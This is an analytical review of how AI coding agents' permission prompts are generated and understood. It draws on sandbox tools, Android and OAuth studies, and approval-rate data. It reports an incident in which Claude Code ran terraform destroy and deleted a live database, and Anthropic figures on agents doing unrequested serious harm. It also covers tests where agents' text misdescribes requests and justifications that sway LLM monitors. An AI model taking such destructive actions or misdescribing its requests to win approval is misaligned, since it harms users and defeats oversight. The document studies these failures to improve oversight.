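Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs, which can run without a prompt if the analysis finds no danger. Uninspectable commands made up 87.0% of the total, including 83.4 percentage points that were uninspectable only because a program was not on the list. If Weng had added all of those programs, the rate would have fallen to about 3.6%.

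But every GTFOBins case that passed without a prompt involved a program on the list. If a text editor is on the list, for example, the user no longer sees a prompt when the agent opens a file in it, or when the agent starts another program from inside it. Adding a program removes the prompts for its ordinary uses and for any misuse that the analysis does not recognise. Removing a program restores both kinds of prompt.

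Better analysis can help without changing the list. When Weng extended the prototype to detect more writes outside the project and more ways of reading passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Joshi's four checks for `git status` also help by letting a harness trust a program under certain conditions instead of always or never. But each check covers only a danger that a programmer has thought of, and Weng doubts that a tool that analyzes only commands can avoid the trade-off.

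### What "uninspectable" means to a user

"This command cannot be inspected" may be accurate, but it does little to help the user decide. In Weng's tests, this mark appeared on 59.5% of misuse commands and 87.0% of normal ones. The rate was lower for misuse partly because GTFOBins covers well-known programs, which are more likely to be on the trusted list. Still, a user who saw the mark would have no reason to think that something was wrong. For `make clean && make`, the prototype would probably show the mark in both projects, because in a smaller test it marked a build file that it could not fully resolve.

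The mark also covers situations that a user would treat differently. In one, the program is not on the harness's list of known programs, and a developer who knows the program can supply the missing information. In another, the command starts a compiled program that the harness cannot read, which is a real risk, especially if the program came with a stranger's project. The harness already detects which situation applies, so its description could include this with no extra work.

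Hossain and colleagues' monitor separates violations from cases where it lacks the evidence to decide. They similarly suggest sending the undecided cases to the user with a statement of what evidence is missing. A harness could also run an uninspectable command in a sandbox like Caper's and replace the mark with a list of the command's effects.

### Effects outside the sandbox

Caper can undo only what happens inside its sandbox, so it cuts off the network. As a result, its report can show only that a command tried to reach a server, not what the server would have done. In *Cordon* (2026), a design for reversing an agent's actions, the harness can likewise roll back changes to local files, but it can only delay, audit or compensate for messages and network requests.

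In February 2026, a developer lost a live database through an effect of this kind. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, alexeyondata describes asking Claude Code to remove duplicate resources from his Amazon cloud account. The duplicates came from Terraform, a program that creates and deletes such resources and tracks them in a state file. During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive from his old computer, which replaced the current state file with an older one. The older file listed the live systems of an online course platform, so when the agent then ran `terraform destroy`, the command deleted those systems, including the database.

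HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that the command removes everything a Terraform configuration manages. This is accurate but leaves out what the configuration was managing at the time. With the newer state file, the command would presumably have removed only the duplicates. With the older one, it deleted the automatic backups and the platform's database, which included two and a half years of coursework. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that the developer could not see.

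According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the user was using a mode that skips permission prompts. But he had read the agent's message saying it was going to run the command, and the plan seemed logical to him, so a prompt showing the same two-word command might not have stopped him.

Caper would not have revealed the deletion either, because without a network Terraform could not have reached Amazon, and the report would have shown only failed connections. However, Terraform can produce a speculative plan, which lists what a command would delete before the command runs. A harness that requested and displayed this plan could have shown the live database by name. This works only for services that offer a preview, and the only preview of a message to a stranger is its text and address.

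Where no preview exists, the harness can at least warn the user that an action is irreversible. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. The harness in *L3M* (2026) determines this by a fixed rule, grading each tool by the least reversible kind of effect the tool can have. It does not start if a tool's effects are declared easier to undo than they are. The grades are coarse, so a tool that runs commands in a sandbox without network access gets the same grade, "wild", as one that runs them with no sandbox.

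Reading a secret is also irreversible, even though it changes nothing. Restoring a snapshot does not remove a password from an agent's context, so Caper withholds a command's output until the approver has decided. YoloFS stops the command when it tries to open a sensitive file. If a build script tries to read the user's private key, the user sees a prompt with the file's path and the word "read", although the agent typed only `cargo build`.

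### Earlier and later steps

An effects report covers one run of one command. In the invoice case from Hossain and colleagues, a report on the final step would be accurate and look harmless, because the agent had copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier. Their monitor caught 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20.0% when they removed its memory of those steps. If a harness adds this history to a prompt, a confidently worded but incorrect summary could mislead the user more than the command alone would.

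Later effects are harder to show. If a command adds a line to a file that runs when the computer starts, Caper's report can show the new line but not what it will do when it runs. Caper's approver has instructions to look for such arrangements, which helps if the line's purpose is clear. A program may also behave differently at another time or outside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against anyone who deliberately delayed the harm or spread it over several harmless-looking commands. A sandbox also can't record what other programs do later, such as the charity's web server publishing a new file.

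### Permission for commands that have not run yet

Standing permissions combine most of these difficulties. Suppose the harness correctly reports that `make clean` deletes only `build/`, and the user chooses not to be asked about the command again. By next month the Makefile may have changed, perhaps because the agent edited it, and the harness could not have run the new version when the user gave permission.

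Harnesses usually save the command and not its effects. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how OpenCode, another coding agent, uses a table of about 130 entries that records how many words identify each kind of command. OpenCode allows anything after those words, so if the user chooses "always allow" for one commit, it saves `git commit *`. The rule is fixed, but a language model wrote the table, so a model's judgement still influences how much the user permits. The pattern also doesn't show that `git commit` can start other programs if the project is set up to run them with each commit.

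YoloFS attaches its rules to files instead. A user could let any command write in `build/` and require a prompt before any change to `src/`. If the Makefile later changed so that `make clean` deleted files in `src/`, the first attempted deletion would trigger that prompt. The user would only need to decide which folders matter, without predicting what future commands will do. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

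Precise limits may also make people more willing to use standing permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system whose "Always Allow" button covers only requests within a stated boundary. The 16 participants chose that button in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% when it covered a whole tool. But 13 of the 16 had said beforehand that they normally use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, so they may not have considered the boundaries.

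Rules about files do not cover payments or messages, and a rule that permits changes to a file permits bad changes as well as good ones. The agent at the charity could use the same permission to correct last year's accounts or to replace them with a blank page.

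## Can users understand the raw descriptions?

A user who reads "Create, change and delete files" in an approval prompt still has to work out what it means for their own files. Phones and online accounts have shown people computed descriptions like this for years, and researchers have tested how well people understand them. Research on AI agents is newer, and in most of it researchers ask people about their habits instead of testing their understanding.

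### Permissions on Android phones

In 2011, an Android phone listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others in a laboratory study. It measured attention and comprehension separately, which few later studies have done.

To measure attention, the researchers asked the laboratory participants to install a coupon app on their own phones and talk through what they were doing. Of the 24 participants in this analysis, four looked at the permissions, ten knew that the page listed permissions but ignored them, and ten had never noticed the list. Similarly, 17.5% of survey respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

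In the comprehension test, each survey respondent read the text of three permissions from a set of 11 and chose what each one would let an app do. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right, and on average people answered 21% correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, but 53% of answers included at least one correct option.

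Some of the mistakes are easy to trace to the wording:

| Text on the phone | What it allowed | A common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Services that cost you money: Directly call phone numbers | Placing calls | Charging purchases to a credit card (31.8%) |
| Phone calls: Read phone state and identity | Reading the phone's number and tracking the user across apps | Seeing whom the user had called (43.0%) |
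| Your messages: Read SMS or MMS | Reading text messages | Reading email (38.5%) |

Android printed the general category in large type and the specific permission in small type below it. Many people seem to have based their answers on the category. The same thing happened when the laboratory participants explained the permissions of an app they already used. On average they explained 39% correctly. Another 29% of the explanations were too broad, and the category heading could account for nearly all of those. One participant saw "Personal Information" above the permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

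Participants also had trouble working out what an app could not do. Felt and colleagues asked them whether their chosen app could send text messages without their knowledge, and nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To rule it out, they had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending messages and that this app lacked it. Agents' prompts also leave users to work out the limits themselves. The charity's prompt lists what the agent gains in /shared/reports, but a user who does not know how sandboxes work cannot tell whether the agent could also send those files to someone. The harness could add a fixed sentence stating the most relevant limit, such as "This does not give the agent network access."

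Android later began to ask for a permission when an app first needed it, which gives the user more context. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested these newer prompts along with the iPhone's. They showed each survey respondent prompts for four groups of permissions and asked what an app could do after the user agreed. Only 6.1% of respondents correctly identified everything the groups allowed.

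The prompts and questions had changed since 2012, so this was not a strict replication, and the two percentages are not comparable. The newer result also reflects a lack of fidelity in the description. Android asked users whether to let Snapchat "make and manage phone calls", but agreeing also let the app read the phone's unique ID, which no reader could have worked out from that sentence. People will score badly on a comprehension test if the text leaves out part of the answer.

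### OAuth consent pages

Access to online accounts is closer to what many agents now request. For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users and invited some of them to a second survey, which 214 completed. Participants in the second survey installed a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their account, so they answered questions about permissions they had actually granted.

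Of the 143 participants with at least one such app, 49% had not known that one or more of the apps in the survey could access parts of their Google account. A third could not remember authorising at least one of them. These people had been through a consent page, so they had either not paid attention to it or forgotten it.

For each of the six most common permissions, more than half of participants were confident or very confident that they knew what it allowed. They had the most trouble with the wording "See your personal info, including any personal info you've made publicly available," which does not list what the information includes. But Balash and colleagues did not test whether the confident participants were right.

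Some participants explained why they had not thought much about granting access. "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," one wrote. These answers suggest a drawback to having Google write the consent page, because a user may take Google's name on it as a sign that Google has vetted the app.

*OAuthHub* (2026), which describes a system for giving apps less of the data in an account, reports a more encouraging result. The system's developers asked people about ordinary consent requests from three apps. 97% understood that Zoom would get full access to the personal data in question, and 94% understood this for Uber and 91% for Notability. Over 40% were more likely to refuse these requests than the narrower ones that OAuthHub makes possible.

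These results look very different from those of the phone studies, but the questions were probably easier. Recognising that an app will get full access takes less knowledge than listing everything that full access includes. The charity's director could see from Google's page that an agent is requesting full access to her calendar and still not realise that the agent could change who else can see it. The OAuthHub result still suggests that people can tell a broad request from a narrow one, and that many prefer the narrow one.

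### What developers say about their own prompts

Coding agents show their prompts mostly to programmers, who should understand commands better than the average phone owner understands permissions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of the 115 practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, and 24.3% said they partly understood. But almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Several felt sure about the output they could see but not about how the agent chose its actions or used their data.

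The practitioners also described how they read a request. They could choose more than one answer:

| Habit | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A user who checks only the file name in a request may not notice whether the agent wants to read the file or delete it. A user who looks only at the command `make clean && make` cannot tell what it will delete in a particular project. When a prompt has a model-written title, as Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` seems to, a user who focuses on the title is relying on the agent's words.

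Practitioners also judge requests by type. Of the respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This rule is reasonable when the main worry is damage to files, but it works badly for a file of passwords, because once an agent has read the file, the user cannot undo that.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked whether people who are careful with an agent's code are also careful with its requests. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

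Respondents were least likely to skip close review when approving requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, but 21% still did so often, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review requests more closely. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

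Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without checking them closely. These developers may simply be more careful, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a developer something concrete to check. If they are right, prompts that show a command's effects, as Caper's reports do, might get more attention than prompts that show only the command. Wu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

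Neither survey shows that developers fail to understand what they approve. A programmer who has often run `npm test` in a familiar project may glance at the request and know exactly what it will do. Wu and colleagues therefore treat approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake. But half of their respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those developers knew that they did not fully understand the code, so a clearer description would help them only if it saved time.

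### What an approval rate measures

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Acceptance rates can also be high outside AI agents. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 Android users for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of permission requests.

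Anthropic thinks that a rate as high as 97% suggests many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate could also be high because most requests are fine. The share of requests that a user refuses, r, depends on three quantities:

r = p · d + (1 − p) · f

Here p is the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, d is the share of those that the user does refuse, and f is the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses anyway. Very different users can all refuse 3% of requests:

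| Requests the user ought to refuse (p) | Share of those refused (d) | Share of acceptable requests refused (f) | Total refused (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| 1% | 0% | About 3% | 3% |

Anthropic's figure fits the users in all three rows equally well. The user in the top row makes no mistakes. The user in the middle row lets through most of the requests they should stop. The user in the bottom row lets all of those requests through and refuses only acceptable ones, perhaps after changing their mind about the task.

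Even if a company knew p and could work out d, it would not have measured comprehension, because people can refuse a request without understanding it. Five laboratory participants in the study by Felt and colleagues gave convincing accounts of having rejected an app because of its permissions. Two of the five did very badly at explaining what permissions meant, and one of those two explained none correctly.

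Anthropic contrasts its 3% refusal rate with a 39% refusal rate for plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users therefore do not accept everything the agent proposes. However, a plan contains many decisions and a user may reject it over any of them, so the higher rate does not prove that users understand plans better than commands.

Saved rules raise the same problem of interpretation. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version in June 2026 had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt; 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as `python`, which permit nearly as much because the agent can write and run any code. Some of those users surely knew this and accepted it to save time, but others may have thought they were approving one harmless program, and the settings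 file looks the same in both cases.

### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic also had a research company run an experiment in which the right answer was known. The company gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

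This measures d directly, and d was low. But it doesn't separate testers who did not read the command from testers who read it and did not see the danger. Others may have understood the danger and not cared, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. People do not forget what a command means in an afternoon, so the decline was probably due to falling attention. The low refusal rate at the start is harder to explain, because inattention, ignorance and indifference could each account for part of it.

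Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which was one of the company's reasons for making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. But the earlier post reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted. It also calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the testers mostly did not do that, for whatever reason.

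The August post also compares harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

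Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not mean that 6.3% of all manually approved sessions end in serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison shows that manual approval fails to stop some seriously harmful actions, but not whether the users in those sessions misread the prompt, ignored it, or understood it and misjudged the consequences.

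### Separating inattention from misunderstanding

The two problems have different remedies. If users understand commands but have stopped reading them, the harness should ask less often, since better wording will do little. The text has to change if users read every word and still misjudge a command's result, and fewer prompts will not help in that case.

A study can separate attention from understanding by pointing people to a request and then asking what it would allow. When Felt and colleagues did this, people looking straight at the permissions still got most answers wrong, so attention alone was not enough. Survey respondents who said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app answered only 30.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 18.6% for the rest.

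There is very little evidence of this kind for AI agents. Salerno and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents. Their own results are self-reports, as are those of Wu and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues scored comprehension in a small experiment, but none of these studies scored developers' predictions of what a shell command, a path pattern or a saved rule would let an agent do.

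The phone studies are therefore the best guide available, but they probably understate how well developers understand raw descriptions. A programmer who reads `rm -r build` knows that it deletes a folder, whereas few phone owners in 2011 could have said what "phone state" was. The comparison with phone owners is much fairer for people like the charity's director, who use agents without having learned to program. It may also be fair for developers when they encounter a tool they have never used.

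Some requests, such as `make clean`, don't give any reader enough information to tell what they will do. Testing people on such a command would measure what the prompt left out, as happened with the phone's unique ID. A good experiment would therefore need requests whose text contains the answer.

### Plain words in place of technical ones

One option is to translate the technical facts into fixed sentences in everyday language. The harness would still compute the description by rule, but the user would read "Delete something" or "Spend money" instead of a tool's name. This is a compromise between showing the raw call and letting the agent explain its request.

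Yan's study, in which people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, shows what can happen when the wording is plain. Every prompt described the action in a short everyday phrase, including the amount or recipient where there was one, and the tool's technical name appeared only if the participant opened an information box. Participants often approved the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, especially in the group that had set its own rules and had chosen to be asked:

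| Action beyond the user's request | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read the user's private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |

The description "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is hard to misunderstand. Most people who approved it presumably knew what would happen and thought it acceptable, perhaps because the money was not real. A clear description lets users choose, but they may still approve something that they had not asked for and that an observer would count as the agent overreaching.

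Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them about examples such as an assistant reading their messages without being asked. Participants in the rules group later saw prompts for 56 actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, or they may have been less careful than they expected to be.

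The study mainly compared ways of making decisions. After statistical adjustment, people who set standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Without the participants who joined the rules group late, the gap was 25.0 points, but only 16 people remained in that group.

All the groups in Yan's study saw the same descriptions of the same actions, so the differences between groups do not show whether the plain wording helped. To measure its effect, Yan would have needed another group that saw the raw tool calls and was otherwise treated the same way. The study also did not test comprehension. Yan asked participants how far they agreed that they clearly understood what each decision allowed, and their answers did not differ reliably between groups, even though their decisions did.

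### How broad should a category be?

Yan's participants set rules for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They mostly chose "ask", probably in part because a category can include actions that a user would judge very differently. For example, "delete something" covered both moving an advertisement to the email trash and permanently deleting an old timesheet, and a rule of "never" or "allow" would have applied to both.

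Breadth cannot be the whole reason. In the simulated day, the user had not requested any of the actions in the private information category, so "never" would not have blocked anything the user had asked for. Even so, 23 of the 35 people in the group chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". They could not have known in advance that the assistant would never need private information, and asking must have seemed the cautious choice.

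The Android headings were also fixed phrases in everyday language, and they misled people. "Services that cost you money" is easier to read than "Directly call phone numbers", but it is less exact, and it led many people to think of their credit cards. Felt and colleagues advised Google to reorganise the headings rather than drop them, and to describe risks instead of resources. For example, "full Internet access" could become "use your data plan".

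That example shows why the translation is difficult. An app with full internet access can use up a data plan, but it can also send the user's contacts to a stranger, which most people would mind more. A sentence about one risk is easier to understand than a technical term that covers them all, but it leaves out the others.

An approval prompt would probably work better if it put the category and the specific facts in one sentence, in the same size text. At the charity, "Delete something" would be too vague and a bare path would be too technical. A fixed template could produce "The agent will be able to change or delete any of the 340 files in the reports folder," with the full path below it. The harness can count the files, so a model doesn't have to write the sentence, and the number might make the user consider what else the folder holds.

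A template can only translate facts that the harness has. For `make clean && make`, a table of known programs could supply "Runs instructions stored in this project," which is plain and true but does not mention deletion. If the harness had first run the command in a sandbox like Caper's, a similar template could produce "Deletes the folders src and .git." Most of the improvement would come from the better information, and the plain wording would let people who cannot read a file path understand it.

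### When a model chooses the category

For the study, Yan assigned all 18 actions to categories by hand. That is not practical for the thousands of tools that agents can now connect to, so Yan also built the language-model classifier described earlier.

The alternative that uses no model is a list of keywords. A rule could look for "delete" or "remove" in a tool's name, for instance. Yan compared the methods on 120 tools that three people had labelled:

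| Method | Correct main action | Complete set of actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| Keywords | 78.3% | 43.3% |
| Broad levels like those of OAuth (read, write, admin) | 75.8% | 16.7% |

The comparison slightly favours the model, because Yan had used 20 of these tools to refine the model's instructions. For a permission prompt, the score for the complete set of actions matters more. If a tool both saves a report and emails it, a label that mentions only saving would get the main action right but omit the emailing, which the user most needs to know about.

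The model is more accurate but less consistent. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels on different runs. The labels for ten clear-cut tools never changed. Two users with the same ambiguous tool could therefore see different categories in otherwise identical prompts.

Yan's software reduces this problem by storing each tool's labels when it first finds the tool. The user then sees the same category every time, even if the first answer was wrong. The software can send doubtful cases to the user, but this helps only when the model reports low confidence. Three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. In Yan's simulation of a user who never allows a certain kind of action, this safeguard reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of permitted tools needlessly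 held up from 4% to 7%.

The labels also describe the tool, not the particular call. A tool that can run any database query might be labeled "delete" because it can delete records, and the user would see that label even when the agent's query only counts them. After a few such warnings, a user could easily start to ignore the label. A harness that also checked each call's arguments could drop the label from a query that only reads data.

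If a model chose the category, a sentence such as "This tool can delete things" is therefore not fully system-generated, even though a programmer wrote the words. It is still safer than an explanation the model writes itself, because the model can only pick from a short list and cannot add a reassuring remark. For widely used tools, a person could check the stored labels once, and the harness could then treat them as fixed. For other tools, the prompt could include the fixed, accurate note "Category chosen by an AI model from the tool's own description," though users would have to learn how to interpret it.

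## What does the agent's own reason add, and when does it mislead?

Even an accurate prompt in plain words can leave the user wondering why the agent is asking. The charity's director can read that the agent wants to create, change and delete files in /shared/reports and still not see what that folder has to do with survey responses. She could not have worked this out from her instruction, because the need arose only when the agent read the project notes. The explanation has to come from the agent because the harness cannot provide it.

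### What a good reason contains

People judge the same access differently depending on its purpose. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a week-long field study of phone use, 80% of participants judged at least one permission request inappropriate. The paper recommends including short explanations in requests, because people's sense of what is appropriate depends heavily on why an app needs the access. Salerno and colleagues likewise conclude that users of agents care whether an action matches what they wanted, as well as whether the system allows it.

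The reason in the charity's prompt, "I need this to save the summary," gives the director very little to go on. The agent could have written something more useful:

"You asked for a two-page summary. According to the project notes, finished summaries should go in /shared/reports as PDF/A, a format for long-term storage. I will add only one new file. I could also save it in the survey folder, where I already have write access."

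This version links the request to the task, explains an unfamiliar term and names an alternative. The alternative may be the most valuable part. The harness can describe the request it received but not other ways to do the job, so without the agent's help the director would see only a choice between approving and refusing the request.

She can check some of these statements more easily than others:

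| Part of the reason | What she can check it against |
|---|---|
| She asked for a summary | Her own instruction, which the harness can display |
| The notes ask for summaries in /shared/reports | The notes, which the harness could quote |
| PDF/A is a format for long-term storage | Nothing in the prompt, but any reference work |
| The agent will only add one new file | Nothing; the folder line permits much more |
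| The survey folder would also work | The harness's list of folders where the agent can write |

A quotation from the notes proves only that the notes contain that sentence. The quotation would still match if someone had planted the sentence there, although the director might recognise that none of her colleagues would have written it. She also can't tell from the prompt what the agent left out, such as that access to a subfolder would have been enough.

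A reason should make the director more willing to approve only if the agent would be less likely to give it for a bad request. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × P(reason | sound request) / P(reason | unsound request)

Suppose she expects 19 out of 20 such requests to be sound, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the agent would write "I need this to save the summary" just as readily for an unsound request as for a sound one, the odds stay at 19 to 1. If a confirmed quotation from the notes is five times as likely to accompany a sound request as an unsound one, the odds rise to 95 to 1. Fluent wording should not change the odds, because a language model can write fluently about any request.

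### Reasons in phone permission requests

Since at least 2014, researchers have studied how people respond to the reasons phone apps give for requesting access. On an iPhone, an app's developer can write a purpose string, a short explanation that the phone displays inside its own permission request. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these strings affect decisions in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (2014). According to Xu's lecture slides on the study, 568 participants approved 74% of requests with a purpose string and 66% of requests without one. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on apps' explanations, cites a finding that reasons make people 12% more likely to agree, which matches the relative difference between 66% and 74%.

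*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) found a larger effect on Android. Its 473 participants used interactive mock-ups of apps that asked for a permission either at launch or when the user reached the relevant feature. Reasons multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73. Participants approved 74% of requests made at launch without a reason and 92% of those made during use with one. The reported odds ratios imply about 81% approval for requests made during use without a reason, so adding a reason there raised approval by about 11 percentage points. This is the closest comparison for an agent, which usually asks in the middle of a task.

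The reasons also made participants feel better informed, though the improvement was smaller when the request came during use. When researchers asked participants to recall a reason they had just seen, 49% of the answers were at least partly correct and 45% were unrelated. The effect on approval remained when the analysis included only participants who had recalled at least one reason.

Those participants were deciding about imaginary installations. Cao (2020) studied 1,780 people in 10 countries who installed an app that recorded permission decisions on their own Android phones over 30 days. They refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one, even after adjustment for other factors. But developers had chosen which requests to explain, so part of the difference may exist because explanations are more common in well-designed apps.

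### Did the content matter?

Tan and colleagues also invented an app called Party Planner and gave its request one of 14 purpose strings. Participants rated some strings higher than others, but approval rates did not differ significantly between strings. Having a reason seems to have mattered more than its content.

The 2021 experiment cannot confirm this, because every reason in it was informative. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) varied the content of the reasons across 320 versions of a request and showed four versions to each of 960 participants. Some versions gave a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, while others stated only that the app needed the permission to work correctly. People who saw a specific purpose felt slightly better informed, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, but were not significantly more likely to approve.

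Reassurance had a clearer effect. The sentence "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" raised the odds of approval by 43%, although participants had no evidence that it was true. A reminder that they could change the permission later raised the odds by 28%. Mentioning a privacy policy on the developer's website, even without a link, made people feel better informed. The agent's promise to "only add one new file" is the same kind of reassurance. It may be the part of the agent's reason most likely to win approval, although it is also the hardest for the director to check.

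A larger and more recent experiment found no effect from either the presence or the content of a reason. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, showed 2,579 American Android users requests for their location from three imaginary apps. The wallpaper app had no need for a location, and people refused its request about equally often whatever the reason:

| Reason shown for the wallpaper app | Refused |
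|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| To improve the service | 43.8% |
| "Your location is needed for app functionality" | 43.9% |
| To improve the service and optimise advertising | 42.1% |

The kind of app made a much bigger difference. Overall, 42.9% of participants refused the wallpaper app, 16.9% refused a local news app and 2.4% refused a ride-sharing app. Only 32% correctly identified the last reason they had seen, or correctly said that there had been none. Inattention doesn't fully explain the result, because Berke and Johnson found no significant effect among that 32% either.

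Differences in experimental design may explain the conflict with earlier results. In the 2014 and 2021 studies, each person saw requests both with and without a reason, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Each of Berke and Johnson's participants saw a reason either every time or never. People may also have become used to these prompts over the years. Cao's field study is a reason not to dismiss the earlier effect altogether, because its participants were using their own phones.

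*When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* (Smith and Jain, 2027) appears to report the same experiment as Berke and Johnson's paper. It adds that reasons could improve people's opinion of Android, as long as they did not mention advertising. If that carries over to agents, a polite reason on every prompt might make users think better of a product without helping them decide whether to grant access.

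Some evidence suggests that a request's purpose can affect whether people agree to it. In an experiment with 950 people on iPhone apps' tracking requests, people were more likely to agree to tracking for other purposes than for advertising, though the result was borderline (p = .05). The phone studies give fairly good evidence that a reason can raise approval, but much weaker evidence that people distinguish good reasons from empty ones. The studies mostly measured how often people agreed and how they felt about it, so they do not show whether reasons help people refuse requests they should refuse. The closest test is the wallpaper app, which more than half of participants allowed to have their location.

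### From phone apps to agents

An agent's reason could be more useful than a phone app's, because the agent writes it for a task that the user set. A person who installs a ride-sharing app already knows why it asks for their location, so the explanation adds little. But the director does not know why the agent is requesting the reports folder, and the agent's reason could be enough to decide whether to grant access.

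The reason is also harder to vet. *SCOPE* points out that developers write phone apps' explanations freely and that the phone does not enforce the guidelines for them. A store can at least inspect an app's fixed explanation before release. An agent writes its reason when it makes the request, so nobody can review it in advance.

Research on AI answers also suggests that explanations can mislead. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions, cites work by Si and colleagues in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT did worse on the questions it got wrong. It also cites a study in which people kept rejecting correct predictions despite explanations. At an approval prompt, the corresponding mistakes would be approving a bad request because the reason sounds convincing, and refusing a good one despite a sound reason.

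Those studies concern answers to questions, and someone approving a request can compare the agent's reason with facts from the harness. More direct evidence comes from language models that review agents' actions. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 poster by Za and colleagues, which found that agents' justifications made these models more likely to approve actions that broke a policy.

### False reasons and simulated approvers

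Kodathala and colleagues also compared displays directly, using their own system, ASU, and no human participants. They used 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an unwanted action from AgentDojo, a public collection of tests for agents. In each, the agent's text described the action the user wanted, but the request was for something else.

Two simulated approvers made the decisions. One compared the card with the task, and the other believed the agent's text whenever the card included any. The table shows how often the unwanted action went ahead:

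| Simulated approver | Display | Unwanted actions that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | Written by the agent | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Compares the card with the task | System-generated, with the agent's reason | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| Trusts the agent's text | System-generated, with the agent's reason | 0.54 | Not given |
| Trusts the agent's text | System-generated, without the agent's reason | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

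The remaining 0.03 came entirely from actions that the policy allowed without asking, so better wording could not have stopped them.

The two approvers represent extremes. The careful one already knew what the correct card would look like, which makes it more reliable than any person. The trusting one ignored the facts by design, so an accurate card could not help it until the reason was gone. Real users probably fall somewhere in between. If a share w of decisions depends on the agent's text and the rest on careful comparison, the success rate with the reason on the card would be about:

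0.03 + 0.51w

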